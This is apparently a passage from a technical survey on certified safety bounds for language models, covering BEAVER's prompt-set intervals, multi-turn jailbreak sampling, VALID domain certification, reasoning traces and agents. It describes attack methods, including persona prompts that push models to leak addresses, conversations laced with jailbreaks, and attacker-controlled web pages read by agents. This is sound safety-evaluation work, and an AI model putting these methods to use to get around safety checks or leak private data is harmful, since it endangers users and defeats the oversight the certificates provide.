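Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts and run BEAVER on each. They define the collection of prompts exactly. For the privacy task it contains 10,000 prompts, made from 50 requests with 200 sets of instructions each. A program writes the instructions by taking a persona that presents the request as legitimate and inserting extra sentences at random, such as one telling the model not to hide an address. There are 4,096 prompts for insecure code and 5,000 for toxicity. BEAVER checked 300 random prompts per task, and the Clopper-Pearson method turned the number of risky ones into a 95% interval:

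| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

The paper's introduction says that at least 42% of the prompts are risky on every task, but the table supports this only for privacy.

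The lower end of each interval guarantees that at least that share of the collection is risky, meaning that H is above 0.1. The upper end limits only the share that BEAVER would prove risky, and prompts that BEAVER leaves open may be risky too. A safety claim should therefore be based on the number of prompts that BEAVER proves safe. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 142 of 300 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B and one for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-4B, this means that at least about 41% of the collection is safe, with 95% confidence.

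Even if all 300 prompts were safe, the rule of three would only bound the risky share at 1%, so a collection of 10,000 prompts could still contain up to 100 risky ones. An attacker would look for those instead of picking prompts at random, and could also use a prompt from outside the collection.

### Conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the same idea to conversations with several questions. They took 68 harmful requests (28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime) and had language models write 100 milder, related questions for each. They linked questions that were similar but not nearly identical. A random walk along these links produces a plausible conversation. In another version, they pick questions at random, and each has a 20% chance of including a jailbreak.

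They sampled 50 conversations for every request and method, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and calculated 95% intervals for the probability of a catastrophic response. The table gives the median limits for the cybercrime requests:

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Linked questions ending close to the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
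| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The method needs only the models' text, so it works on closed models. But it samples both the questions and the answers instead of searching, so its bounds are purely statistical. BEAVER's bounds are certain for each prompt and statistical only across prompts.

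The result depends heavily on which conversations are tested. Claude Sonnet 4 looks fairly safe in the first column, but the results in the second prove substantial risk. Fifty conversations are also too few for the method to show that a model is very safe. Even if none of them goes wrong, the interval is 0–7.1%, and lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 370 conversations with no failures. The limits are medians, so half of the requests may have worse ones.

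### Every possible prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) obtains a bound for every prompt by changing how the system generates text. Its method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model that is trained only on text about the permitted subject, such as medical questions, and does not receive the user's prompt.

The main model proposes a response y of N tokens. If the main model's probability for y is more than 2^(kN) times the guide's probability, G(y), the system rejects y and tries again, up to T times, before declining to answer. The limit k is a setting.

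The bound follows in two steps. A response that passes has a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) under the main model, whatever the prompt was. The system has T chances to produce it, so

probability of y, for any prompt ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise the bound by changing the prompt. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, then with k = 3 and T = 1 the bound is (8 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²².

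The medical test used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. To bring every off-topic answer in the test set below 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of medical answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

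The certificate rules out any single harmful response that is likely, but it does not limit H. Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the bounds over all unwanted responses is intractable because nobody can list them, so they set the overall certificate on a finite test set. They suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests per second and whose operator can tolerate one unwanted response a year. That bound is enough for one particular response, but if a thousand different unwanted responses all reached it, the service could produce around 300 a year.

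The guide also can't distinguish harmful on-topic answers from harmless ones. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good reply to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to a question about showering. A medical system could let dangerous medical advice through in the same way.

In principle, tree search could fill part of this gap. Any response that the system gives with probability τ or more, to any prompt, must have a probability of at least τ / (T × 2^(kN)) under the guide. The guide ignores the prompt, so it has only one output tree. A closed search of that tree down to the lowest such threshold would prove that no prompt can make the system give a harmful response with probability τ or more. For 16 tokens, τ = 10⁻⁴ and T = 1, the search would take at most about 40 million passes of a small model if k = 0.5. But k = 5.35 best separated medical from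 off-topic answers, and that value raises the limit to about 10³¹ passes.

### Reasoning traces

BEAVER caps outputs at 16 or 32 tokens, so its certificates don't cover anything the model would write afterwards. That is acceptable for email addresses, since every address in the test is shorter than 16 tokens. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a certificate with these caps may not cover the answer at all.

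At 0.3 nats per token, a typical trace of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. No complete response reaches any practical τ, so the claim that no likely harmful completion exists is true but nearly useless. Suppose a model ends every trace by giving out the same private address with probability 0.5. The address then appears in half of all responses, even though each trace leading to it is extremely unlikely. Its probability is the sum over all those traces, and the reach probability of one trace is not an upper bound on that sum.

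Wadhwa and colleagues get around this by sampling the traces and searching only the answers. For each task, they drew 50 traces for each of ten prompts from two reasoning models, then ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow each trace.

| Model and task | Answers proved risky / safe / open, out of 500 | Prompts with both risky and safe answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, toxicity | 238 / 50 / 212 | 7 |
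| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, insecure code | 230 / 81 / 189 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, toxicity | 110 / 1 / 389 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, insecure code | 365 / 135 / 0 | 5 |

For many prompts, the verdict depended on which trace the model wrote, so a certificate for one trace is weak evidence about the prompt as a whole. Reading the trace can also fail to reveal the risk. Wadhwa and colleagues inspected insecure-code cases in which a safe trace led to a risky answer, and found that the code drafted in the trace stopped just before the dangerous line, which then appeared in the answer.

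Sampling traces and then searching their possible answers gives no better upper bound on H than ordinary sampling. If BEAVER proved the answers safe after all 50 traces, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of traces lead to answers it couldn't prove safe. Since "safe" still allows a 10% chance of harm, H could be as high as 0.15. Sampling 50 complete responses and finding them all harmless would limit H to 0.058 with far less computation. The search is more useful for showing that a harmless-looking trace leads to a likely harmful answer.

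### Agents

An agent is a model that acts on outside systems, for example by running commands or opening web pages, and reads their replies. Its search tree contains these replies as well as the model's tokens, and the model's weights don't determine how likely a reply is.

If the agent runs in a simulator that always gives the same reply to the same action, the replies add no branches to the search. The search works as before, provided it can reset the simulator each time it returns to an earlier prefix. Some harms become easier to judge. For example, deleting a file that has no backup is an irreversible violation whatever the agent writes next. But the certificate covers only that simulator, with its particular files and web pages.

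If the replies vary, the tester can assign them probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do for a user's questions, but the result depends on those probabilities. Alternatively, the tester can allow for any reply by counting only the model's own tokens in μ and treating every reply as certain. The result is still a valid upper bound, but the limit of L/τ passes no longer holds, because it requires the probabilities of all prefixes of the same length to add up to at most 1. A 20-token web page could take 10⁹⁴ forms, and the search would have to consider the model's response to each one.

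An attacker who controls a page that the agent reads can pick the worst of the inputs that the certificate doesn't cover. VALID's bound would still hold, because it covers every input, including web pages. It would protect against actions to which the guide assigns a very low probability, but sending a file to a stranger may not be one of them if sending files is part of the agent's job.
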